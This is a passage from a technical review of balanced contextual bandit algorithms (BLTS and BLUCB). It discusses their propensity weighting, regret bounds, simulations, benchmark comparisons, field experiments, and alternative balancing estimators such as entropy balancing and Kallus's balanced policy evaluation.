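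The claim is closer to true when the model is wrong. If the learner fits one mean for both groups, whose true means are 0.7 and 0.3, the weights give more weight to the large residuals of group B, which the model fits badly. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the estimated standard error rises by about a fifth, from 0.0077 without weights to 0.0094 with them. But the noise alone gives the weighted mean a standard error of 0.0108, so the learner still underestimates its uncertainty. Balancing can prolong exploration through the residuals of a misspecified model, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

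The remedy is standard in survey statistics and costs little. With $\hat\sigma_a^2$ as the weighted average of the squared residuals, an implementation can use

$$V_a = \hat\sigma_a^2\; B_a^{-1}\left(X_a^\top W_a^2 X_a + \lambda I\right)B_a^{-1}.$$

The squared weights in the middle of the formula correct for counting a heavily weighted observation as several observations, and the term $\lambda I$ keeps the variance large in directions where the arm has no data. If all weights are 1, the formula reduces to $\hat\sigma_a^2B_a^{-1}$, as in LinTS. The formula still assumes that the noise is equally large in all contexts.

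### Where the propensities come from

BLTS estimates its propensities by repeating the random draws, but not from the beliefs the learner held when it made the choice. In each repetition it picks a past round at random, takes the posterior distributions from the end of that round, draws a reward prediction for every arm in context $x_s$ and notes which arm wins. The share of repetitions that arm $a$ wins is its propensity. With enough repetitions this approaches the average over all past policies,

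$$\bar p_a(x) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{u=1}^{t} p_{a,u}(x),$$

where $p_{a,u}(x)$ is the probability of arm $a$ in context $x$ under the policy of round $u$. This is a *pooled* propensity. Dimakopoulou and colleagues justify it by treating the time at which a context arrives as random.

The simulation adds some error. With 100 repetitions, the estimate of a propensity of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.04, and because the weight is the inverse of this estimate, the weights are on average about 4% too large. An arm with a propensity of 0.01 has more than a one-in-three chance of winning none of the 100 repetitions, in which case the threshold prevents a division by zero.

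BLUCB chooses arms deterministically and estimates propensities by fitting a multinomial logistic regression, with one category per arm, to the contexts and choices of all earlier rounds. These propensities are also pooled, because the regression does not use the round number as an input.

It is less clear what these weights accomplish. If LinUCB had applied the same rule in every round, a classifier good enough to reproduce the rule would give each chosen arm a probability close to 1, so all weights would be close to 1 and BLUCB would behave like LinUCB. The weights differ from 1 only because the rule changed over time or because the logistic regression fits it imperfectly. Changes in the rule are a reasonable source of variation if people arrive in random order, since similar people then face different rules by chance. An imperfect fit only adds error to the weights. In contexts where no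 past rule chose an arm, BLUCB has no observations of that arm to weight.

### Pooled propensities and those of the actual round

An alternative is to store the probability with which the learner chose the arm in each round. Suppose 1,000 students of one kind arrive. The learner gives exercises with probability 0.5 to the first 100 and with probability 0.02 to the other 900, so the expected number of observations is 50 early and 18 late.

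| | Weight of each early observation | Weight of each late observation | Total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity of the round | 2 | 50 | 1,000 | 22 |
| Pooled propensity, 0.068 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 1,000 | 68 |

Both methods weight the 68 observations to represent all 1,000 students. But with the propensities of the actual rounds, 18 observations carry 90% of the weight, and the estimate is only as precise as one from 22 equally weighted observations. The pooled weights cause no loss of precision here.

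Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* that this advantage holds quite generally when estimating a new policy's value from the records of several old, fixed policies. Dividing by each old policy's own propensity and dividing by the average propensity both give unbiased estimates, but using the average never gives higher variance. In their small example, one old policy resembles the new one and the other does nearly the opposite. With one record from each, using the average lowers the variance from 64.27 to 12.43. Discarding the record from the dissimilar policy lowers it further, to 4.27, so averaging isn't always the best use of the data.

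Pooling also weakens the overlap requirement. Dividing by each policy's own propensity requires every old policy to give positive probability to every action the new policy might take. Dividing by the average propensity requires only one old policy to do so for each action. This could help a bandit, whose later policies often nearly rule out some arms.

However, the theorem assumes that the old policies were fixed in advance and that contexts always come from the same distribution. It also concerns averages of rewards, whereas BLTS uses the weights in a regression. In a bandit, each policy depends on earlier rewards, which changes what the weights can correct. Suppose the learner in the example cut the probability of exercises to 0.02 because the first 50 scores were unluckily low. If each score is weighted using its own round's propensity, the 18 later scores dominate the average and largely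 offset the bad start. The pooled weights are all equal, so the weighted average equals the unweighted one and keeps all the bias from the low early scores. Pooling therefore lets BLTS avoid much of the noise that inverse-propensity weights add, as described in the last section, but it also loses their correction for this bias.

The formal reason is that a pooled propensity can change after the reward arrives. A high reward in round 10 can make the arm more likely in rounds 11 to 1,000, which raises the pooled propensity and lowers the weight of that same reward. The derivation of unbiasedness requires a weight fixed before the reward arrives. Guo and Xu therefore use the selection probability given the history and context of the actual round. Kim, Kim and Paik (2021) do the same in *Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling with Linear Payoffs*. They also reject the threshold because it introduces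 bias. When their algorithm draws an arm whose selection probability is too small, it redraws up to a fixed number of times, so it seldom needs a very large weight.

Pooling can also produce the wrong weights when the mix of people arriving changes over time. If the students in the example had all come during the last 900 of 1,000 rounds, their true propensity would have been 0.02. The pooled figure of 0.068 includes 100 rounds in which none of them arrived, and gives each observation a weight of 14.7 instead of 50. The paper's simulation with an unrepresentative first batch does not satisfy its assumption of random arrival times. The 50 early cases start with weights of 3, but these weights drift as later policies enter the pool.

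If the learner randomises, storing each round's propensity seems the safer default, because the theory still applies and anyone can compute pooled weights later. Pooled weights are attractive when the policy changes slowly, arrivals are stable and the main worry is a misspecified model.

### What it costs to refit the weights

A LinTS update takes little computation. The learner adds one term to $B_a$ and one to $X_a^\top r_a$. It can update the inverse in about $d^2$ operations, where $d$ is the number of features, no matter how many rounds have passed. Agrawal and Goyal emphasise that each step then needs only one Gaussian draw and a maximisation over the arms.

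In each round, BLTS as printed recomputes the propensity of every past observation of the chosen arm. If three arms each receive a third of 10,000 rounds, BLTS computes about 17 million propensities, each with its own simulations. With $M$ repetitions, $K$ arms and $n_a$ observations of the chosen arm, one round takes on the order of $n_a M K d^2$ operations, so the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. BLTS must also store the old posteriors, roughly one vector and one $d\times d$ matrix per round. BLUCB refits a logistic regression with about $Kd$ coefficients to the whole history at each update.

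A learner that uses the propensity from the actual round needs none of this. It runs one batch of simulations for the current context, stores the weight, and adds $w_t x_t x_t^\top$ to $B_a$. Computation per round no longer grows with the length of the history, unless the learner also reselects $\lambda$ by cross-validation. A learner that wants pooled weights could refit them only once per batch of, say, a few hundred cases.

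### Unbiased for each range of contexts?

A single weighted regression estimates only the best overall fit, which Guo and Xu call a projection parameter, so the claim that it gives unbiased reward estimates for each range of contexts is not true.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues word the claim more carefully in the extended version, where the learner can obtain "more accurate" estimates for each value of the context. This does not hold in general either. In the example with earlier courses, weighting made the prediction worse for students with one earlier course.

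A narrower version of the claim does hold, provided that there is overlap and the threshold does not alter the weights. With enough data and a negligible penalty, the weighted regression then makes the residuals average to zero over the population when multiplied by any feature in the model. If the model has an intercept, its average prediction over everyone is therefore right. The weighted line predicts 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70 for the three equally large groups of students, which averages 0.40, as do the true means of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. If the model also includes an indicator for a range, a feature that is 1 inside the range and 0 outside, the average prediction within that range is right too. An unweighted regression guarantees this only for the mix of people to whom the policy gave the arm. A designer who worries about a particular group should therefore include an indicator for it.

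Dimakopoulou and colleagues call reweighting "doubly robust", which may explain the stronger claim. They take the term from work that compares policies on past data by estimating an average difference in outcomes. A doubly robust estimator adds a weighted average of residuals to the model's prediction. BLTS and BLUCB fit a weighted model and use its predictions without adding the residual term.

### The regret bounds

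Dimakopoulou and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(T) = \tilde O\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{K\,T^{1+\epsilon}}{\epsilon}}\right)\ \text{for BLTS},\qquad R(T)=\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{TdK}\right)\ \text{for BLUCB}.$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The number $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, enters BLTS through $\alpha = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon}$. A smaller $\epsilon$ brings the bound's growth in $T$ closer to $\sqrt T$ but increases the factor $1/\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon = 1/\ln T$, which requires knowing $T$, makes $T^\epsilon$ a constant, and the bound becomes $d\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms.

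The theorem assumes that each arm's mean reward is exactly linear in the context, that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that contexts and coefficients are bounded. The contexts can otherwise be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary who has seen all earlier results.

The proof for BLTS, in the appendix of the extended version, begins by multiplying each context and its noise term by $\sqrt{w_s}$, which turns the weighted regression into an ordinary one. The weights lie between 1 and $1/\gamma$, so the rescaled noise is still bounded in the required sense. Let $s_a(x) = \sqrt{x^\top B_a^{-1}x}$ measure the uncertainty about arm $a$ in context $x$. The rest of the argument has four steps.

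1. With high probability, every estimate $x^\top\hat\theta_a$ is within about $\sqrt d\,s_a(x)$ of the true mean, for all arms and all rounds at once.
2. Every random draw is within about $\sqrt{d/\epsilon}\,s_a(x)$ of the estimate, because Gaussian draws rarely stray far from their mean.
3. The chosen arm had the highest draw. The reward lost in a round is therefore at most about $\sqrt{d/\epsilon}$ times the sum of two uncertainties, that of the chosen arm and that of the best arm.
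4. The best arm's uncertainty is, summed over rounds, at most about $\sqrt{T^\epsilon}$ times the chosen arm's. An arm chosen $N_a$ times contributes at most about $\sqrt{dN_a}$ to the latter sum, since each choice makes the arm less uncertain. Adding up over $K$ arms with $\sum_a N_a = T$ gives $\sqrt{dKT}$.

Multiplying the factors gives the bound. The first three steps work for any weights between 1 and $1/\gamma$, not just inverse propensities, provided that the learner fixes each weight before it sees the reward. When the linear model is correct, the unweighted regression is already consistent, so there is no misspecification bias for balancing to remove. According to the theorem, weighting does not slow the rate at which regret grows, and the theorem cannot show that weighting helps. The authors say that their bounds are not tight, and they base the practical case for balancing on experiments,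 in which BLTS usually had lower regret than LinTS.

The proof also covers somewhat different algorithms from the printed ones. In the proof, each weight is set in the round where it arises and then stays fixed, while the printed BLTS recomputes all the chosen arm's weights from later posteriors. For BLUCB, the proof covers a variant modelled on SupLinUCB, which Agrawal and Goyal describe as a complicated algorithm that uses UCB as a subroutine. Such algorithms sort the observations into separate sets so that past rewards do not influence which observations enter a regression. The simpler BLUCB does not do this, so the theorem does not automatically extend to it.

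The random draws in BLTS may also be too small. The estimate for the best arm can be too low by about $\sqrt d\,s_a(x)$, and the learner recovers only if a draw makes up the difference reasonably often. Agrawal and Goyal therefore scale their draws by $\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)}$ times a noise constant. The $\alpha$ in the BLTS theorem contains no $\sqrt d$, yet the appendix refers to their analysis for the fourth step, which depends on that factor. Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, constructed cases in which LinTS without such enlarged draws loses a constant amount per round for a time exponential in $d$. These cases require a mismatch between the true noise or prior distribution and the one LinTS assumes, and they concern unweighted LinTS with one shared coefficient vector. They don't refute the BLTS theorem, but they are a reason to want the fourth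 step written out. Enlarging $\alpha$ by a factor of $\sqrt d$ would raise the bound to about $d^{3/2}\sqrt{KT}$.

The comparison with LinTS is also less exact than "matching" suggests. The BLTS paper compares its result with a bound of $d^2\sqrt{T^{1+\epsilon}}/\epsilon$ for LinTS, while the current version of Agrawal and Goyal's paper gives the smaller of $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ and $d\sqrt{T\ln K}$, up to logarithmic factors. The extra $\sqrt K$ for BLTS comes from estimating $K$ separate coefficient vectors instead of one.

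Later papers quote the result in two forms that are not equivalent. Kim, Kim and Paik repeat the original form, which depends on the number of arms, as does *Squeeze All* (2022). *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Thompson Sampling* (Kim, 2025) lists it as $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the same as for LinTS. With $\epsilon = 1/\ln T$, the original form is smaller when there are fewer arms than features and larger when there are more.

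## What did the experiments find?

In tests by its developers, BLTS beat LinTS both in a simulation with an unrepresentative start and on 300 classification datasets. BLUCB also beat LinUCB on the datasets and in the simulation with a correct reward model, but it had almost no advantage in the simulation when the model was misspecified. A larger comparison by other researchers favoured weighted regression over two other uses of the same weights, but it did not compare weighted with unweighted regression. BLTS was also used in a field experiment with several thousand people, but the experiment did not include an unweighted version for comparison.

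### A simulation with a misleading start

The simulation by Dimakopoulou and colleagues begins with the 50 cases from one small region described earlier. Later cases have two features, $x_0$ and $x_1$, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Let

$$q = \tfrac12(x_0+1)^2+\tfrac12(x_1+1)^2.$$

The mean reward is $q$ for arm 0, 1 for arm 1 and $2-q$ for arm 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Arm 2 is therefore best inside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ around the point (−1, −1), and arm 0 is best outside it. The initial batch comes from the centre of this circle, where $q$ is almost 0, so arm 0 looks like the worst arm even though it is best for about 65% of later cases.

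Choosing the wrong arm lowers the reward substantially in this setting. Choosing the best arm for every case yields an average reward of 2.36. A learner that stops choosing arm 0 but chooses perfectly between the other two averages 1.18, and one that always chooses arm 2 averages 0.

Each run lasts 10,000 rounds. In one version the learners fit linear and quadratic terms, which can match the rewards exactly, and in the other they fit only linear terms, so their model is misspecified. The best linear approximations over the whole population are $2+x_0+x_1$ for arm 0 and $-x_0-x_1$ for arm 2, so a learner that finds them assigns arm 0 wherever $x_0+x_1$ is above −1 and arm 2 elsewhere. That rule yields an average reward of 2.18, so a misspecified learner can still do well if it finds these approximations. The table gives the share of runs in which each algorithm found the best assignment that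 its model allows.

| Algorithm | Correct model | Misspecified model |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 51% | 29% |
| BLUCB | 79% | 30% |
| LinTS | 84% | 39% |
| BLTS | 92% | 58% |

With the misspecified model, weighting alone raised LinUCB's share by one point, randomisation alone by ten, and the two together by 29. BLTS still missed the best assignment in 42% of these runs.

The main text doesn't give the number of runs or the criterion for having found the assignment. If there were 100 runs, the 8-point difference between LinTS and BLTS under the correct model would be less than two standard errors, and the 19-point difference under the misspecified model would be about 2.7. The paper also reports that, with the correct model, LinUCB needed 240 observations to find the assignment and BLUCB needed 110, while BLTS needed only 20 with the misspecified model. These figures must come from illustrative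 runs, since LinUCB failed to find the assignment within 10,000 rounds about half the time.

### Which observations gained weight?

Dimakopoulou and colleagues explain the advantage of BLTS by what happens to arm 0.

1. The initial batch provides about 17 observations of each arm, all with a weight of 3.
2. When cases start to arrive from the whole population, the learner gives most of them arm 2 and a few of them arm 1. It soon has data from regions where arm 2 does badly, so it corrects that estimate without help.
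3. The low estimate for arm 0 lasts longer, because it keeps the learner from trying the arm. Under Thompson sampling, a random draw occasionally puts arm 0 on top for a case far from the batch.
4. BLTS gives this unlikely choice a large weight when it refits arm 0. The estimate rises, the learner tries arm 0 more often, and further data complete the correction.

Suppose the learner has tried arm 0 on five such distant cases, each with a propensity of 0.05. Without weights, they make up 5 of 22 observations, or 23%. With a weight of 20 each, against 3 for each of the others, they carry 66% of the total weight. A threshold of 0.2, the highest in the experiments, would cap their weights at 5 and reduce their share to 33%. Even without weights, distant observations pull strongly on a fitted slope, so their influence is greater than these shares.

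This explanation works if each weight comes from the arm's probability in the round when it was chosen, but it doesn't fit the pooled propensities that the paper prescribes for BLTS. Near the initial batch, arm 0 yields about 0 and arm 2 about 2, and with so little noise the learner is nearly certain of this after 50 cases. Later policies therefore choose arm 0 even less often there than elsewhere. Averaging over past policies then gives the batch's observations of arm 0 at least as much weight as the distant ones. Either the code used different propensities, or BLTS gained in some other way, for example through its uncertainty estimates.

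BLUCB's logistic regression has less of this problem because it learns from the contexts that actually arrived. Early on, arm 0 appears in about a third of the cases near the batch and almost never elsewhere, so the regression gives a distant observation of arm 0 a low propensity and therefore a large weight. With the correct model, LinUCB eventually tried arm 0 on a few distant cases, and weighting them let BLUCB recover sooner.

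With the misspecified model, which lacked quadratic terms, LinUCB and BLUCB both rarely chose arm 0 for a long time because their estimates for it were too low. This left BLUCB with hardly any observations of the arm to weight. The problem was worse without quadratic terms, probably because the uncertainty bonus was smaller. For the same data and penalty, adding features to a model can only raise $x^\top B_a^{-1}x$ or leave it unchanged. The quadratic terms therefore increased the uncertainty bonus for arm 0 far from the batch, which made the learner more likely to try it there.

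The extended version by Dimakopoulou and colleagues also tests a remedy that doesn't use weights: keeping the assignment rule simple. Each simulated case has 102 features. Two determine which of three arms is best, 51 shift the rewards of all arms equally, and the rest are noise. The experiment compared Thompson sampling based on ridge regression with a version based on the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. On 1,000 randomly assigned cases, the two regressions predicted about equally well, but in a bandit of the same length, the lasso version had clearly lower regret. Features irrelevant to the choice of arm had influenced the ridge version's early assignments, so cases assigned to different arms also differed in features that affected their rewards.

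### The comparison on 300 datasets

A classification dataset contains the correct label for every case. To turn it into a bandit problem, researchers treat the features as the context and the classes as arms. The learner picks a class and receives only a reward, which is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues did this with 300 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and measured how often each learner picked the wrong class. BLTS did better overall than LinTS, LinUCB, BLUCB and the policy-search algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues. BLUCB did better than LinUCB but worse than LinTS, so an unweighted learner that randomised again beat a weighted one that did not. The paper shows these results in scatter plots with one point per dataset. It doesn't give the number of datasets on which BLTS won or the average reduction in errors, so it is hard to tell how large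 the benefit was.

A linear model rarely fits a 0/1 reward exactly, so these datasets involve misspecification that nobody designed to favor the weights. The result is therefore stronger evidence about misspecified models than the simulation is. It is not evidence about groups that are missing early on, because the authors shuffled every dataset, which made the first cases a random sample of all cases. Shuffling also guaranteed the random arrival times that the pooled propensities rely on.

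The balanced algorithms also had an extra setting to tune. LinTS had three candidate values of $\alpha$, while BLTS had three values of $\alpha$ and four thresholds, or twelve combinations. Even if the settings differed only by luck, the best of twelve would tend to look better than the best of three. The main text mentions no separate data for choosing the settings, so some of the measured advantage may come from having more combinations to choose from.

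Most of the problems were also small and simple. Of the 300 datasets, 210 had at most 1,000 cases and 243 had only two classes. With two classes, a reward of 0 for one arm means that the other arm would have yielded 1. A learner could therefore in principle infer the missing reward that makes bandit problems hard, although learners that fit a separate regression for each arm don't do this. In medicine or education, a bad result with one arm is little evidence of how another would have done.

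### The bake-off

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) reports a larger comparison on 525 multiclass datasets and eight others. It does not include BLTS or LinTS. The closest methods it includes are *reductions*, which turn bandit data into a problem that standard supervised-learning software can solve. The paper uses losses instead of rewards, so lower is better. Let $\ell_t$ be the observed loss in round $t$ and $p_t$ the stored probability of the chosen arm $a_t$.

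Inverse-propensity scoring (IPS) applies the estimate from Exp3 to losses: $\ell_t/p_t$ for the chosen arm and 0 for every other arm. The doubly robust reduction (DR) starts from a fitted model's prediction $\hat\ell(x_t,a)$ for every arm and corrects the one for the chosen arm:

$$\hat\ell_t(a) = \hat\ell(x_t,a)+\frac{\ell_t-\hat\ell(x_t,a_t)}{p_t}\,\mathbf 1\{a=a_t\}.$$

Both then pass the estimates to a cost-sensitive classifier, which searches for the policy with the lowest total estimated cost. Importance-weighted regression (IWR) instead fits a weighted regression to the observed losses and picks the arm with the lowest predicted loss. BLTS fits a similar regression to rewards, but IWR uses weights of $1/p_t$ from the actual round.

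Suppose the learner chose an arm with probability 0.1 and observed a loss of 1. The model had predicted 0.8 for this arm and 0.5 for another.

| Reduction | Chosen arm | Other arm |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | estimated cost 10 | estimated cost 0 |
| DR | estimated cost 2.8 | estimated cost 0.5 |
| IWR | observed loss 1 with weight 10 | no observation |

IPS and DR can produce cost estimates far outside the range of possible losses. IWR always fits the observed loss, and only the weight becomes large.

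Bietti and colleagues tested the reductions with two exploration methods, ε-greedy selection and bagging. Bagging approximates Thompson sampling by training several policies on random resamples of the data and choosing each arm with a probability equal to its share of the policies' votes. For each pair of reductions, the researchers counted the datasets on which the first had a significantly lower average loss than the second, at the 5% level, and subtracted those on which its loss was significantly higher. They tuned the settings on each dataset.

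| Net significant wins | Bagging | ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| IWR over IPS | 59 | 133 |
| IWR over DR | 28 | 155 |
| DR over IPS | 42 | −63 |

IWR performed better in all four of its comparisons. Its larger margins with ε-greedy may be due to larger weights. With ten policies in the bag, an arm with a single vote has a probability of about 0.1 and a weight of 10. With ten arms and $\varepsilon=0.05$, an arm that the learner tries only at random has a probability of 0.005 and a weight of 200. Bietti and colleagues mention that IWR can use their software's special update rule for large weights. They also attribute the result to the difficulty of cost-sensitive classification, which the software can solve only approximately. IWR may therefore have performed better partly because it poses an easier computational problem.

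This supports weighted regression as a way of using inverse-propensity weights, but it doesn't show that the weights themselves help, because the comparison contains no unweighted regression with the same exploration. Methods without such weights did well elsewhere in the bake-off. RegCB did best overall. It fits an ordinary regression and picks the arm with the lowest plausible loss, much as LinUCB picks the arm with the highest plausible reward. A greedy method, which always picks the arm with the lowest predicted loss and never explores on purpose, was a close second. On 330 held-out datasets with fixed settings, the greedy method had 50 net wins over bagging and 54 over ε-greedy, both of which did best with IWR.

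The greedy method also explores less, so its success is not evidence against weighting. Bietti and colleagues suggest it worked because the contexts varied enough that the learner tried different arms anyway. They also note that greedy learners can fail badly on some problems and that their data did not change over time. As in the 300-dataset comparison, shuffling ensured that varied cases arrived from the start. An initial batch of similar people would remove much of the variety that the greedy method relies on.

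Besides weighting, loss coding and tuning affected performance. Recoding the greedy method's losses from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0 improved performance significantly on 136 datasets and worsened it on 42. This net gain of 94, from only subtracting a constant, is larger than the gain from IWR with bagging. With fixed settings on the held-out data, the greedy method had ten net wins over Cover-NU, a policy-search method derived from the work of Agarwal and colleagues, but it had 93 net losses when settings were tuned separately on each of 530 datasets. Bietti and colleagues suggest this may be because Cover-NU had the most settings to tune and the greedy method had few. An advantage in tuning could have helped BLTS against LinTS in the same way.

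### A field experiment with BLTS

Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, used a version of BLTS to look for ways to reduce the sharing of false COVID-19 cures. A chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed participants true and false posts and asked which ones they would share. Each of the 40 arms combined one of eight messages to the participant, such as tips for spotting false news, with one of five labels on the false posts, counting a control in each set. The reward was half the number of intended shares of true posts, minus the number for false posts.

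The learning stage had 4,761 participants in four batches. The algorithm assigned the first batch of about 2,300 people uniformly at random, then updated its model after roughly every 800 people. Every arm kept an assignment probability of at least 1/400, a tenth of its probability under uniform assignment.

The average reward under adaptive assignment was −0.445, and Offer-Westort and colleagues estimate that uniform assignment would have given −0.456. The difference of 0.011 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.054 to 0.076, so the experiment does not show that adaptive assignment improved results. In a later stage with 10,531 new participants, asking people to judge the accuracy of an unrelated post raised the reward by 0.066 relative to the control. If the average arm had done no better than the control, giving this treatment to everyone after the first batch would have raised the learning-stage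 average by about 0.034. That is roughly one standard error of the estimated difference, so the experiment was probably too small to show an improvement.

The experiment could provide even less evidence about balancing, because no group received assignments from an unweighted version of BLTS for comparison. The first batch was assigned uniformly, so all its weights were equal. The weights could therefore affect assignments only in the last two batches, which contained about a third of the participants.

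The authors suspect that early results misled the algorithm. After the first batch, it favoured a training video and a request to explain one's reasons for sharing. It then largely dropped both, and by the last batch it favoured the accuracy question and Facebook's own tips. Inverse-propensity weights could not have prevented this, because the early preferences came from data collected under uniform assignment.

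Offer-Westort and colleagues chose BLTS because of the simulations by Dimakopoulou and colleagues. They also ran their own simulations, using a model fitted to the first batch. They call the benefits "directionally consistent" with the earlier results but give no numbers. They warn that LinTS or LinUCB may do better in other settings.

### An experiment that used a different weighted method

Susan Athey, who co-authored the BLTS papers and the misinformation study, also worked on an experiment on charitable giving that used a different algorithm. In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022), Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues showed each participant one of eight charities and asked how people like them would feel about donating to it, on a scale from −10 to 10. They wanted to learn which charity to show to whom, while still getting good ratings during the experiment.

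Their algorithm, TreeBagging, computes a doubly robust score for every charity and participant, fits 50 small decision trees to resamples of these scores, and assigns charities in proportion to the trees' votes. Every charity also keeps a minimum probability of being assigned, which falls slowly during the experiment. After 1,500 participants this minimum was still about 8%, compared with the 12.5% each charity would have under uniform assignment, so no inverse-propensity weight could exceed about 13.

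The 1,560 participants in the learning phase gave an average rating of 3.365. The estimate for uniform assignment, from a separate group, was 1.913, but its standard error was 0.831. The evidence for targeting was stronger. The rule learned from the data scored 5.653 with new participants, compared with 4.687 for showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single charity.

Athey and colleagues also compared algorithms, though not BLTS, in simulations based on data from their pilot and main experiments. Linear Thompson sampling with unweighted regressions had the lowest regret during the experiment in every setting. In one set-up, its average regret per participant was 4.18, compared with 4.44 for TreeBagging and 5.55 for uniform assignment. But in most settings, its data led to a slightly worse final rule than data from uniform assignment, while TreeBagging's data led to a rule about 1% better.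 TreeBagging's floor forces it to keep showing unpopular charities, which raises regret however the regressions are weighted, so these results don't separate the effect of weighting from that of extra exploration.

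## Which other estimators aim at the same balance?

Inverse-propensity weights balance the contexts seen under an arm only on average over many runs, so in a single run chance can leave a group with too little weight. Some estimators avoid this by choosing weights that match the contexts that actually arrived, while doubly robust estimators use a reward model to compensate for the remaining imbalance. All the tests of directly balanced weights described here used data logged by an earlier policy. Doubly robust methods have also worked inside bandits, as in the charity experiment, but the evidence for the two Thompson sampling versions below comes only from simulations with exactly linear rewards.

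### When chance upsets the balance

In the two-group example, the learner chose an arm with propensity 0.1 for each of the 200 people in group B, so the expected number of observations is 20, but there is about a 9% chance of 14 or fewer. Suppose it is 14, while group A contributes 720 observations as before. To leave out noise, let every reward equal its group's mean, which is 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B. The average reward over all 1,000 people is then 0.62.

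| Estimator | Total weight of A | Total weight of B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 720 | 14 | 0.692 |
| Inverse-propensity weights, divided by 1,000 people | 800 | 140 | 0.602 |
| Inverse-propensity weights, divided by their sum | 800 | 140 | 0.640 |
| Weights that match the group shares | 800 | 200 | 0.620 |

Dividing by 1,000 gives an unbiased estimate over many runs, but in this run the missing weight of 60 has the same effect as 60 people with a reward of zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as a weighted regression does, makes group B count for 15% of the population instead of 20%. Matching the shares removes the error by giving each of the 14 people a weight of 200/14 ≈ 14.3 instead of 10.

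Estimating the propensity within group B as 14/200 = 0.07 and inverting it gives the same weight. Estimated propensities can therefore give a more accurate average than the true ones, even if the learner has stored the latter. With many features, though, hardly any two cases are alike, so one has to decide which differences matter.

### Balancing chosen features

If the reward is linear in the features, matching their averages is enough. Let the weights $w_i$ on an arm's observations sum to 1, and let $\bar x$ be the average context of everyone who arrived. If $\sum_i w_i x_i = \bar x$, then $\sum_i w_i\,x_i^\top\theta_a = \bar x^\top\theta_a$ for any coefficients $\theta_a$, so the weighted average of the rewards has no error apart from noise. Many sets of weights satisfy this condition. Hainmueller's entropy balancing picks the set closest to equal weights in relative entropy. Zubizarreta's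 stable balancing weights have the smallest variance among those that match the averages within a chosen tolerance.

Neither method protects against imbalance in a feature that nobody thought to balance. In our student example, equal numbers of students had taken 0, 1 or 2 earlier courses, and their mean scores with exercises were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The policy assigned exercises with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows what happens if we balance only the mean number of earlier courses, which is 1, with no tolerance.

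| Weights | Shares of students with 0, 1 and 2 courses | Estimated mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47%, 47%, 5% | 0.23 |
| Stable balancing | 14%, 71%, 14% | 0.29 |
| Entropy balancing | 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.32 |
| Inverse-propensity | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.40 |

The true mean is 0.40. Both balancing methods match the average number of courses exactly, but they give too much weight to the middle group because the average is also 1 when everyone has taken one course. Adding an indicator for two earlier courses would fix this. Inverse-propensity weights don't require choosing which features to balance, provided the propensities are right.

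Approximate residual balancing, developed by Athey, Imbens and Wager for data with very many features, combines imperfect balance with a reward model. For an arm with $n_a$ observations, it solves

$$\min_w\ \zeta\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2+(1-\zeta)\,\big\lVert \bar x-X_a^\top w\big\rVert_\infty^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad 0\le w_i\le n_a^{-2/3}.$$

The first term keeps the weights even, and the second penalises the largest remaining imbalance in any single feature. The constant $\zeta$, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off. The estimate is then

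$$\bar x^\top\hat\theta_a+\sum_i w_i\,(r_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta_a),$$

where $\hat\theta_a$ comes from a lasso or similar regression. Whatever imbalance the weights leave affects the estimate only through errors in $\hat\theta_a$. In the example with 14 observations, $n_a$ is 734 and the upper limit is 1.2% per person, so group B can get at most 17% of the weight instead of 20%. If the regression includes a group indicator, its predictions supply the rest and the estimate is still 0.62.

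### Letting an optimiser find the imbalance

Kallus (2017), in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replaces the list of features with a whole class of functions. The aim is to estimate from $n$ logged records what a new policy $\pi$ would have earned on the same people. For the weighted average $\frac1n\sum_i w_i r_i$, the error is

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a\big(w_i\mathbf 1\{a_i=a\}-\pi_a(x_i)\big)\,\mu_a(x_i)}_{\text{imbalance}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\varepsilon_i}_{\text{noise}},$$

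where $\mu_a(x)$ is the arm's mean reward in context $x$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in the reward. Nobody knows $\mu_a$. Kallus therefore looks for the weights that minimise the largest squared imbalance that any function in a class of smooth functions could produce, plus a penalty on the squared weights. The weights must be non-negative and sum to $n$. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. In the two-group example, if the new policy gives everyone the arm, the imbalance vanishes when the weights total 800 and 200, so a small penalty leads to roughly the matched weights.

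Kallus tested the method on one simulated problem with 100 records, two features and five arms. The policy to evaluate was the optimal one, with a true value of 0.852. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error over 1,000 repetitions, with and without a fitted reward model.

| Weights | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity, true propensities | 2.209 | 4.196 |
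| Inverse-propensity, estimated propensities | 0.568 | 0.428 |
| The same, divided by their sum | 0.463 | 0.692 |
| Balanced | 0.280 | 0.251 |

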